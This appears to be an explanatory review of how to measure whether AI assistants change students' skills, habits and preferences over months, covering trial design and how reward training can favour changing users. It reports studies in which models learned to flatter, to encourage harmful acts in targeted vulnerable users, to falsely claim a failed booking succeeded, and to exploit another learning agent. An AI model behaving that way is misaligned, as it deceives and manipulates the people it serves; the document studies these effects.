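# Measuring whether AI assistants change how their users learn over months

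## What it means for an assistant to change how someone learns

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, explain material and write text on request. Some are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others are tutors that a school, company or research team has built on the same kind of model and instructed to teach. Learning is among the most common uses of AI assistants. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users. People of college age write almost half of the messages it receives, and over a quarter of their messages are about learning.

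Researchers have more recently asked whether an assistant also changes the people who learn with it, and for how long. Most experiments on this question have lasted minutes or weeks. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 studies strong enough to support causal claims and concludes that they do not yet show whether AI tools produce long-term learning gains.

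### One student, four kinds of change

Suppose Ines, who is fifteen, starts using an assistant for her mathematics homework in September and still uses it in June. Her skill may have changed, meaning what she can do without an assistant. Her study habits may have changed too, in how much effort she makes, how long she stays with a problem and when she asks for help. Her beliefs about the subject, or about how good she is at it, may have shifted. She may also have come to prefer the assistant to her textbook, her teacher or the friend she used to ring. Her learning trajectory is the path these changes take over the year.

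These changes may not occur together, so researchers have to measure them separately. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured both skill and persistence. People recruited online answered five reading-comprehension questions, and some participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then answered three more questions alone. On those three, the participants who had started with the assistant got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. A skipped question is usually one not answered correctly, so giving up more often could account for up to half of the 13-point gap, with skill accounting for the rest. The session took about 13 minutes and the researchers did not test participants again, so it is unknown how long either change lasts.

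Learners can also misjudge how much they have learned. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students and gave some of them one of two tutors built on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT Base worked much like ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave hints without the answer. Students who had practised with GPT Base did worse on a later exam than those who had practised without AI, yet they did not think they had learned less. Students who had used GPT Tutor did no better than the no-AI group but believed they had done significantly better.

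As for preference, Walker and colleagues describe a German experiment in which 50 student teachers analysed physics data with either a chatbot or Excel. The chatbot's users enjoyed the work more and preferred the method, with no significant difference in what they learned. (With 50 people, a modest difference could easily have escaped notice.)

### Good homework is weak evidence of learning

In October Ines's homework marks go up, but they now reflect the assistant's work as well as hers. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) separate performance, which is what someone does during a task with whatever support is available, from learning, which is a lasting change that the person can carry to other occasions without the support. The distinction is much older than AI. A student who crams the night before a test may pass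 it and remember little a month later. Yan and colleagues criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure "student learning" and reported a large gain in "academic performance", which they think mostly reflects success at the immediate task.

The Turkish experiment shows how much students' practice marks depended on the assistant, because GPT Base made many mistakes. When asked "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues compared practice problems on which its reasoning always failed with problems on which it never did. They estimated that the difference lowered its users' marks by 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to students without AI. On the matching exam problems, which students solved alone, the estimated effect was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance. So if the company behind Ines's assistant releases a better model in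 January, her homework may improve again even if she has not changed.

An unassisted test, taken with no AI available, measures what a person can do alone. It is called a retention test if it comes days, weeks or months after the learning, and a transfer test if it sets new problems that need the same skill. Scores with and without AI often disagree. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which researchers randomly gave some students earlier access to AI. Those students scored higher on homework but had no detectable advantage on the midterm, which they took without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did best at a game with AI help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). The help may not have harmed their skill, since weaker players may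 simply have relied on it more, but either way a high score with help was a poor guide to what a player could do alone.

### The missing comparison

Suppose Ines takes a test without the assistant in September and scores 60 out of 100, then scores 66 on an equally difficult test in June. The assistant may not explain the improvement, because she has also had ten months of lessons. Its effect on her is the difference between her June score and the score she would have had in June without it. No test can measure that second score, because she did use the assistant.

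A fall in performance is as hard to interpret as a rise. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI at several centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Loss of skill would explain the drop, but so would a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload over the same months.

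Nobody can know how one student would have done without the assistant, but researchers can estimate it for a group. Suppose Ines's school draws lots among 400 students, offers the assistant to 200 and leaves the other 200 as a comparison group. Because chance alone decided who got the offer, the groups should be alike on average in ability, motivation, family and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. The comparison group's June average is then an estimate of what the other group would have averaged without the offer.

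| Average score, no AI available | September | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the assistant | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Not offered it | 60 | 69 | +9 |

In this invented example, students offered the assistant improved by 6 points and would have improved by 9 without it, so the effect is −3 points. To compare this with effects on other tests, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much students' scores vary. If the SD is 15, the effect is −3/15, or −0.2 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

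Chance alone can also produce a gap of this size. For two equal groups of *n* students, the typical chance difference between their averages is about √(2/*n*) SD. With groups of 200, that is 0.1 SD, so an effect of 0.2 SD is only just distinguishable from chance. With groups of 36, it is 0.24 SD, and the same effect would be indistinguishable from chance. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, examined the studies in a recent meta-analysis of AI in education and found a median of about 35 to 37 students per group.

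The choice of unit affects how large a difference looks. The Turkish students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower on the exam than the comparison group, which is 5 marks in 100, or about 0.2 SD. The percentage sounds the worst because the comparison group averaged only 32. Contractor and Reyes let some of 211 American undergraduates use AI to study an unfamiliar topic, and those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unassisted test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gain shrank by almost half in points but by only a quarter in SDs, from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores on the second test were less spread out.

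About 70% of the students whom Contractor and Reyes allowed to use AI did so, and the 7.2-point gain is an average over everyone allowed to use it, including those who didn't. This is an intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between people offered the assistant and people not offered it. Non-users are counted because students who choose to use an assistant differ from students who don't, so comparing those two groups would lose the benefit of assigning access by lottery. If the offer affected only the students who took it up, the gain per user was about 10 points.

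### Access, behaviour and training

"The assistant changed how Ines learns" can mean three different things, and each needs a different comparison group.

The claim that an assistant changed how someone learns may mean that having an assistant at all made the difference. Establishing this access effect requires offering the assistant to some students at random and withholding it from others, as in the table. The effect can be positive or negative. GPT Base lowered scores in Turkey, and ChatGPT raised them among the American undergraduates. The settings differed in many ways. For instance, the Turkish students were practising mathematics that their teachers had already covered, while the Americans were reading and writing about a topic new to most of them. The effect also depends on what students without the assistant do instead, so a chatbot may improve learning compared with a textbook but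 worsen it compared with a good class.

More narrowly, it may mean that the way the assistant behaves made the difference, such as giving answers where it could have given hints. To establish this, researchers must give everyone an assistant and vary only its behaviour. Chung and colleagues ran such a comparison for five months in ten Taipei high schools. All 770 students whose results they analysed took the same Python course with the same chatbot tutor. For half, an algorithm picked each practice problem to suit the student's progress; the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI. Because every student had the tutor, the study can't show the effect of having access to one, and a class with no tutor might have scored higher than both groups.

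An access effect also doesn't show which of the assistant's behaviours caused it, because students with access encounter all of them. In the Turkish study, GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: it withheld answers, and its instructions contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Either could have protected the students, so the result doesn't prove that hints are safer than answers. Walker and colleagues report another experiment in which American college students who received the answer and an explanation at once later outscored students whose chatbot made them work through hints first. Contractor and Reyes found that gains faded among students who had AI write their essays and lasted among those who used it to explain things. But the students chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

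The most demanding claim concerns the assistant's training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and examples. They then have it write responses to prompts, rate the responses, and adjust the model to make highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The training signal is the score that this process increases. It can reflect whether an answer is correct, whether a second model trained to predict people's preferences rates it highly, or whether users clicked thumbs-up. It does not include whether Ines can factorise a quadratic in June unless a developer builds that in. What people like and what helps them can differ even within a single task. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions with the help of written plans, and concludes that training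 models on users' preferences is misaligned with what helps them.

A training effect is a change in learning caused by what the assistant was trained to maximise. To establish one, researchers need two versions of an assistant trained identically except for that goal, random assignment of students to versions, and a final test taken without the assistant. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta met the first two requirements in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained three chatbots identically except for the weight given to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart emoji, then randomly assigned real users to them. The heaviest weight raised heart reactions by 28% and made the chatbot's tone more positive and "bubbly". The team did not test whether users learned more or less.

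Evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects learning does not show that its training caused the effect. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model with the same training and differed only in their written instructions, so training cannot explain any difference between their students. Even where the training did change, it may have changed in several ways at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's model that flattered and agreed with users too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thinks that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed, but the update included other changes, and no comparison separated their effects.

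Training an assistant to score higher on teaching quality also may not change what students do. Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, trained a system to choose among teaching styles to raise another AI's score for teaching quality. The score rose from 0.647 to 0.694 with simulated students, but did not rise with 359 real Dutch high-school students. Practice exercises followed 19.1% of the real students' conversations when the system used its preferred choices, compared with 19.6% under the old fixed instructions.

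Meta's experiment does not support the stronger claim that an assistant behaves as it does because changing users raised its score. The reward was attached to single responses, and a user whom the chatbot has not changed can still give a warm goodbye a heart. When the training optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". To support the stronger claim, a researcher would have to show that some lasting change in users, such as a habit of asking sooner, raised the score.

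### Good teachers do this too

Shaping means changing how a user learns in a direction that raises the training signal. The change may leave the user better or worse off, though the term sounds sinister.

Ines's mathematics teacher, if she is good at her job, is also trying to change Ines's skill, habits and beliefs, and might be glad to become the person Ines turns to first. Liu and colleagues open their paper with a mentor whose student keeps coming back for solutions to coding problems. Eventually the mentor stops solving them and talks to the student about persistence and what it means to learn. The mentor is deliberately trying to change the student's habits, against what the student asked for, and most people would call that good mentoring. An assistant would likewise have failed as a tutor if it hadn't changed Ines at all.

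Asking whether the system was optimizing for a score doesn't help much either. The algorithm in Taipei did this by choosing the problems it predicted would raise each student's measured performance the most, and the students learned more. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests this was because they engaged more with the practice. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) also set out to raise engagement, on the chatbot platform Chai. Training signals based on whether users carried on chatting and accepted the replies increased the share who kept coming back by up to 30% over a month. A record of how often people returned might look much the same in both places.

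## How training could reward an assistant for changing its users

Suppose the company behind Ines's assistant trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, adding up each student's clicks over a term. In September Ines likes to work problems out herself, so she gives hints a thumbs-up and full answers a thumbs-down. Because the model's responses vary, some students happen to get mostly full answers. After a few weeks many of these students no longer want to struggle with a problem, and by November they give every full answer a thumbs-up. If the students who got mostly full answers give more thumbs-up over the term than those who got hints, training will make full answers early in the term more likely for everyone, including Ines, who did not want them.

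Training favours whatever tends to come before a high total, and here that includes a change in the student. It can therefore make students dependent without anyone at the company deciding to, and without the model planning it. The same process could also help Ines. If students who get hints understand more by November and like the assistant better for it, training will favour hints. If the company counted only the click that follows each response, an early answer would get a thumbs-down from Ines, and its later effect on her would not count towards the score.

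### A model of a user who changes

The usual mathematical model of training by reward is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function is fixed, which amounts to assuming that the person giving the scores never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩:

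- S is the set of states of the world outside the user, such as which exercise Ines has reached.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the user could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she would rate the assistant, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the user, given the present ones and the assistant's action.
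- Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a user in cognitive state θ would give to a step. Each θ has its own scoring function.

The user's next cognitive state, θₜ₊₁, depends on the assistant's current action, aₜ, so what the assistant does now affects how the user will score it later. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, an assistant influences a user if it changes the probabilities of the paths her cognitive state could take, compared with doing nothing. A training objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it influences the user.

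Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If the system does nothing, Bob returns to his natural state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system's objective is the sum of his scores over H steps. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, the score is −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100H − 200. If it always does nothing, the total is 10H.

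| Steps (H) | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob therefore earns more total reward than leaving him alone once the horizon H, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward, exceeds two. The threshold depends on how content Bob is when left alone. If doing nothing in his natural state earned v points a step instead of 10, influence would earn more only when H exceeded 200/(100 − v), which is 4 steps if v is 50 and 20 steps if v is 90. If v is 100 or more, influence never earns more.

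Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a user with two cognitive states and a change that cannot be undone. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon it will score higher overall by causing the change. For Ines, much depends on whether a dependent student clicks thumbs-up more often than an independent one, which can only be determined from data.

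Carroll and colleagues argue that defending the change because Bob is so much happier afterwards assumes that the two versions of Bob score on the same scale and that their scores can be added up. Both assumptions are contested. They also show that the same numbers can apply to a case that looks much more benign. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, she dislikes it when her AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Some people would call this good coaching, and others would call it paternalistic.

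### Which version of the user gives the scores

In the calculation above, Bob scores each step as the person he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

Σₜ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time implicitly maximise something similar, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. (Earlier research, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises, had described how such systems can gain by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.)

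A natural remedy is to learn the user's preferences at the start and ignore any later change. This is the initial-reward objective:

Σₜ Rθ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is now to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Suppose a developer learned Ines's preferences in a bad week, when she was sure she couldn't do algebra and only wanted the answers. An assistant trained on those preferences would still be giving her answers in June. Asking her again every few months might not help, because she would give the same reply if the assistant had kept her in that frame of mind.

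The initial-reward objective can also change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy at every step.

Chatbot training may be closer to a third objective, final reward, which scores every step by the user's preferences at the end. Carroll and colleagues make this comparison because people usually rate a chatbot's response after reading it. Under final reward, influencing Bob earns more reward than doing nothing even when the horizon is a single step, because Bob gives +100 for being influenced once he is converted, but only +10 for doing nothing if he is not. Training on single responses therefore doesn't rule out influence, since a response can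 flatter or mislead the reader before she rates it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that permits influence only when every version of the user would prefer the result to inaction. All eight have flaws. Some lead to influence that people would probably reject, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### How far ahead the training looks

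A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing a study habit takes three weeks, a system whose training covers only one conversation cannot learn that the change increases its reward. A longer horizon also leaves more time to make up for an early loss of reward, as with Bob.

But planning further ahead can also remove an incentive. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because it loses readers. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon might similarly discourage an assistant from doing Ines's homework if she would later fail her exam and blame the assistant, but it will not help if she never connects the two.

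It can be hard to tell what horizon a real system has. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each training step started from a fixed piece of conversation and optimised only the next response. But Meta also ran seven-day trials that randomly assigned users to different versions, and used the results to choose between training methods. If one version had changed its users within the week so that they chatted more, it would have done better in the trial, even though each training step optimised only a single response. Nie and colleagues did not investigate whether this happened.

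### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how such incentives can affect a language model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate users. The simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

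Harmful behaviour emerged or grew in all four kinds of conversation the researchers set up, often within a few cycles. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, because those users rewarded encouragement. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, users gave bad ratings if the model admitted the error, so it learned to pretend that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

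Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement to take drugs, because it may seem unrealistic that every user would. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them to take drugs, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint.

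Targeting of this kind would be very hard to detect from a group's average. Ines's school offered the assistant to 200 students. If 2% of them, or four students, were vulnerable and each lost a full standard deviation, the group's average would fall by only 0.02 SD, a fifth of the typical chance difference between groups of that size.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and more often steered users away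 from booking, which is harder to detect.

The model's reasons for giving harmful advice are hard to establish. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before responding, that reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn, however, that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its response.

These experiments are limited evidence that training can reward an assistant for changing people. The therapy and political conversations ended after a single response, so the model was mostly learning which users already rewarded bad behaviour. The advice conversations come closest to Bob's case. Users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model gained by changing what they did. But the researchers had written that good experience into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic.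 When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond the level with one or two steps.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, but they point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. That study is evidence that models can learn to win approval they don't deserve, although it does not show a lasting change in the raters.

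### Training on real users' feedback

Developers have since published more about training on real users' reactions. In the Meta experiment on heart emojis, the reward applied to single responses, but Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of what users did later. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. This may be because people who already liked the chatbot were more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

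The chatbot seems to have learned more about what earns a heart than about its users. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. The two versions trained on hearts began to end conversations, and asked about half as many closing questions such as "How can I help you further?" A system that had learned to keep people talking would presumably have done the opposite. Average helpfulness scores from a separate model also fell, by 4% with the lighter weight on hearts and by 16% with the heavier one. Han and colleagues suggest using retention and trust as rewards in future, but caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a response.

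Nie and colleagues had a similar experience with Meta's social chatbots. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public raised engagement. In the live trial of the other version, active users' engagement with it fell by 2.9%, although the preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would find more engaging, had favoured it over the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations. Training had exploited errors in the preference model, and Meta afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. Nie and colleagues also used predictions of whether users would keep chatting or click thumbs-up to help select training examples, but they describe how to use such signals well as rewards in reinforcement learning as an open question.

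OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, had also looked good before release. OpenAI says its standard evaluations were favourable and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the update. It later changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage, then withdrew the update. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

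OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether that would help depends on how people respond to months of flattery. Training for long-term satisfaction would discourage flattery if users tire of it, as readers tire of clickbait, but could reward it more if they come to expect it. The episode can't show which would happen, because the update was live for only a few days.

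Some training signals may favour this kind of influence less strongly than users' clicks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a standard preference model for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, by generating several responses to the same message and keeping the one the model scored highest. Sometimes the highest-scoring response was one that could undermine the user's judgement, even though a better one was available. But the model did not strongly favour such responses overall, unlike users' approval ratings in real Claude conversations. Training on its scores might therefore do little to encourage or eliminate them.

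Several researchers want developers to measure longer-term effects and train on them. *Position* (2026) argues that current methods favour whatever feels supportive in the moment, and that commercial pressure to keep users engaged makes this worse. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes rewards based on how users change over time, including signs that they are losing skills. The effect on Ines would depend heavily on which long-term measure the developer chose. Her satisfaction in June depends on what she has come to like by then, so an assistant could raise it by changing her tastes. Her score on a mathematics test she takes alone would be harder to raise that way, though training on it could still favour narrow test preparation.

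*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers choose a baseline, such as an assistant that intervenes as little as possible, and cap how far a user's preferences may move from where the baseline would have left them, both at each step and in total. This would have protected Bob, but a tight cap could rule out some of the best teaching, because the preferences of a student who comes to love mathematics also move far from the baseline.

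### When one learner steers another

Researchers have studied a more direct version of this problem in AI systems that learn alongside each other. In opponent shaping, one learner, the shaper, acts to steer what another learns. An early method, LOLA (2018), calculates how the shaper's behaviour will affect the other learner's next update. It requires knowledge of the other's learning rule and predicts only one update ahead. A later method, M-FOS (2022), avoids both limits by training the shaper on its total reward over many of the other learner's updates.

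*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this second approach to language models. Two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, played simple games against each other in episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated after every episode to improve its score in a single episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes to improve its total score across all five, so its reward covered a period in which the first copy was learning. The shaper also saw a running count of both players' past moves.

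One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Two ordinary learners playing each other ended up always defecting and earned 1 point a round each. A shaper playing an ordinary learner averaged 3.96 points, while the learner averaged 0.10. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it cooperated, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Giving an ordinary learner the running count of moves was not enough to produce this result.

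Shaping could also help both players. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but either can hunt a hare alone for less. Pairs of ordinary learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30 points each. With a shaper in the pair, both players averaged 3.96.

In these experiments, unlike in the studies of user feedback, the shaper came to behave as it did because changing another learner raised its score. But that learner was another small language model, which chose between two moves and learned only from its score in the game. Ines also learns from her teacher, her friends and her exam results, and she can close the app. The experiments therefore do not show that an assistant can steer what a person learns.

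## Running field experiments that last a term or longer

In a field experiment, researchers choose students by lottery and offer them an assistant in the schools and courses where they already study. Unlike an experiment on simulated users, this can show whether real students' skills and habits change over a term or a year. Its success depends largely on what researchers decide before the first lesson: whom to randomise, what the comparison group gets, how long to run the experiment and what to measure.

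### Whom to randomise

Ines's school chose by lot which individual students got the assistant. This gives the most precise estimate of the assistant's effect for a given number of students. But Ines can lend her login to a friend in the comparison group, and her teacher can't plan lessons around an assistant that half the class doesn't have. Researchers therefore often randomise whole classes, year groups or teachers.

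In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned one or two of the three year groups in each of 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, to use Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. They kept the same assignments for two school years. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomised instructors at the University of Maryland. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 instructors added an AI study assistant to their courses and 15 taught without it.

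Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The number of classes therefore matters more than the number of students. UMass Amherst describes a semester-long study by the economist Christian Rojas and colleagues that had only two classes. They encouraged 29 students in one section of an economics course to use tools such as ChatGPT and barred the 28 students in the other section from using AI. They found no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades. But if a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, two random classes will typically differ by about 0.45 standard deviations before anyone uses AI, however large they are. The two sections had the same lectures and exams, which would narrow that gap, but researchers still can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between the two classes.

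Researchers can also randomise something smaller than a student. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial that Google DeepMind and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, ran in five British secondary schools. The trial randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor who wrote the messages or an AI model that drafted them for a human to check. Students did at least as well in the AI sessions. This design yields many comparisons from few students, but it can't show the effect of a year of either kind of tutoring because the same student can get both.

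### What the comparison group gets

If the comparison students continue their usual lessons, a trial measures the combined effect of the assistant and everything introduced with it. In a Tennessee trial, the chosen year groups spent their existing remedial mathematics sessions practising on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo, an AI tutor, with one click. The other year groups had their usual remedial sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included practice software without a chatbot. The AI tutor was therefore only one of several differences between the groups. They also did different exercises, and Khan Academy chose its exercises based on each student's test scores.

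To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would have to give the comparison group the same software without the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low randomised access to an AI tutor in a separate experiment in the same district, but that experiment lasted only one lesson. The tutor made students more accurate on the next question. Its estimated effect on a short test a week later was positive but small and imprecise.

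### How long to run and what to fix in advance

Students practise less in a school year than the timetable suggests. Tennessee's timetable allowed more than two hours of remedial mathematics a week, but schools cancelled or shortened sessions for tests, trips and staff absences. Students in the chosen year groups averaged about half an hour of practice a week, which came to 5.7 hours over the first year and 10.8 hours over the second. If the trial had ended after one year, it would have found an effect of 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

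More students leave during a longer trial, and the company may change the assistant partway through. In January 2026, a few months before the end of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default. That change made no detectable difference to how often students wrote to Khanmigo.

A long trial also produces many measurements, including marks, attendance, log-ins and survey answers. If an assistant has no effect and researchers check 20 unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers can guard against this by publicly registering their main outcomes before they see any results. Oreopoulos and Low registered two, the state's annual exam and MAP, a mathematics test that the district gives all its students three times a year. They have so far published only the MAP results. The state exam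 will be a useful check because Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose exercises, so the practice may suit MAP unusually well.

### When students ignore the offer

The intention-to-treat effect is an average over everyone offered the assistant, so it shrinks when fewer people use it:

effect of the offer = share who use the assistant × average effect on those users

If an assistant raises its users' scores by 0.2 SD, offering it to students raises their average score by 0.12 SD when 60% of them use it, but by only 0.03 SD when 15% do. Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the effect of the offer by the share of offered students who use the assistant. This works only if the offer doesn't affect students who ignore it and if nobody in the comparison group uses the assistant.

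In Tennessee, students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis. Students in the chosen year groups therefore spent only 61% of their terms in the sessions during the second year. The intention-to-treat effect that year was 0.084 SD, which implies about 0.14 SD for a student who took part all year. The larger number isn't stronger evidence, because its margin of error grows in the same proportion. It is also too high if students kept benefiting from the sessions after they left.

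Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers the larger number, 0.14 SD, which he calls "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a reasonable guide for a student who will stay in the sessions all year. A school district deciding whether to buy the programme should expect an average closer to 0.084 SD, because many of its students will leave the sessions too.

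Use can be low even when schools set aside time for it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI literacy platform with elementary-school students. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students with dedicated time for the platform used it for only minutes a week, and adding human tutors increased use without raising achievement. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* summarises a research brief that reports the same pattern across evaluations of AI tutors.

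Barshay describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who could use Goblins, an AI tutoring website. The study did not assign access at random. It avoided the dilution by comparing students who solved at least two problems a week with similar students who used the site less or not at all. The heavier users scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test, but they may have done so simply because they were more motivated.

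### How many students a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. This is a realistic target, since Oreopoulos and Low report that mathematics practice software has generally raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD in experiments. If the researchers randomise individual students, the number they need in each arm (each group in the trial) is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

- d is the effect to detect, in SDs. Because it is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students.
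- 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold. If the assistant has no effect, the gap between the groups will exceed 1.96 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance gap) only 5% of the time.
- 0.84 comes from the trial's power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that really exists. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would miss it. For 80% power it has to be 0.84 standard errors larger.
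- The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups.

With d = 0.10, n is about 1,570 students per arm.

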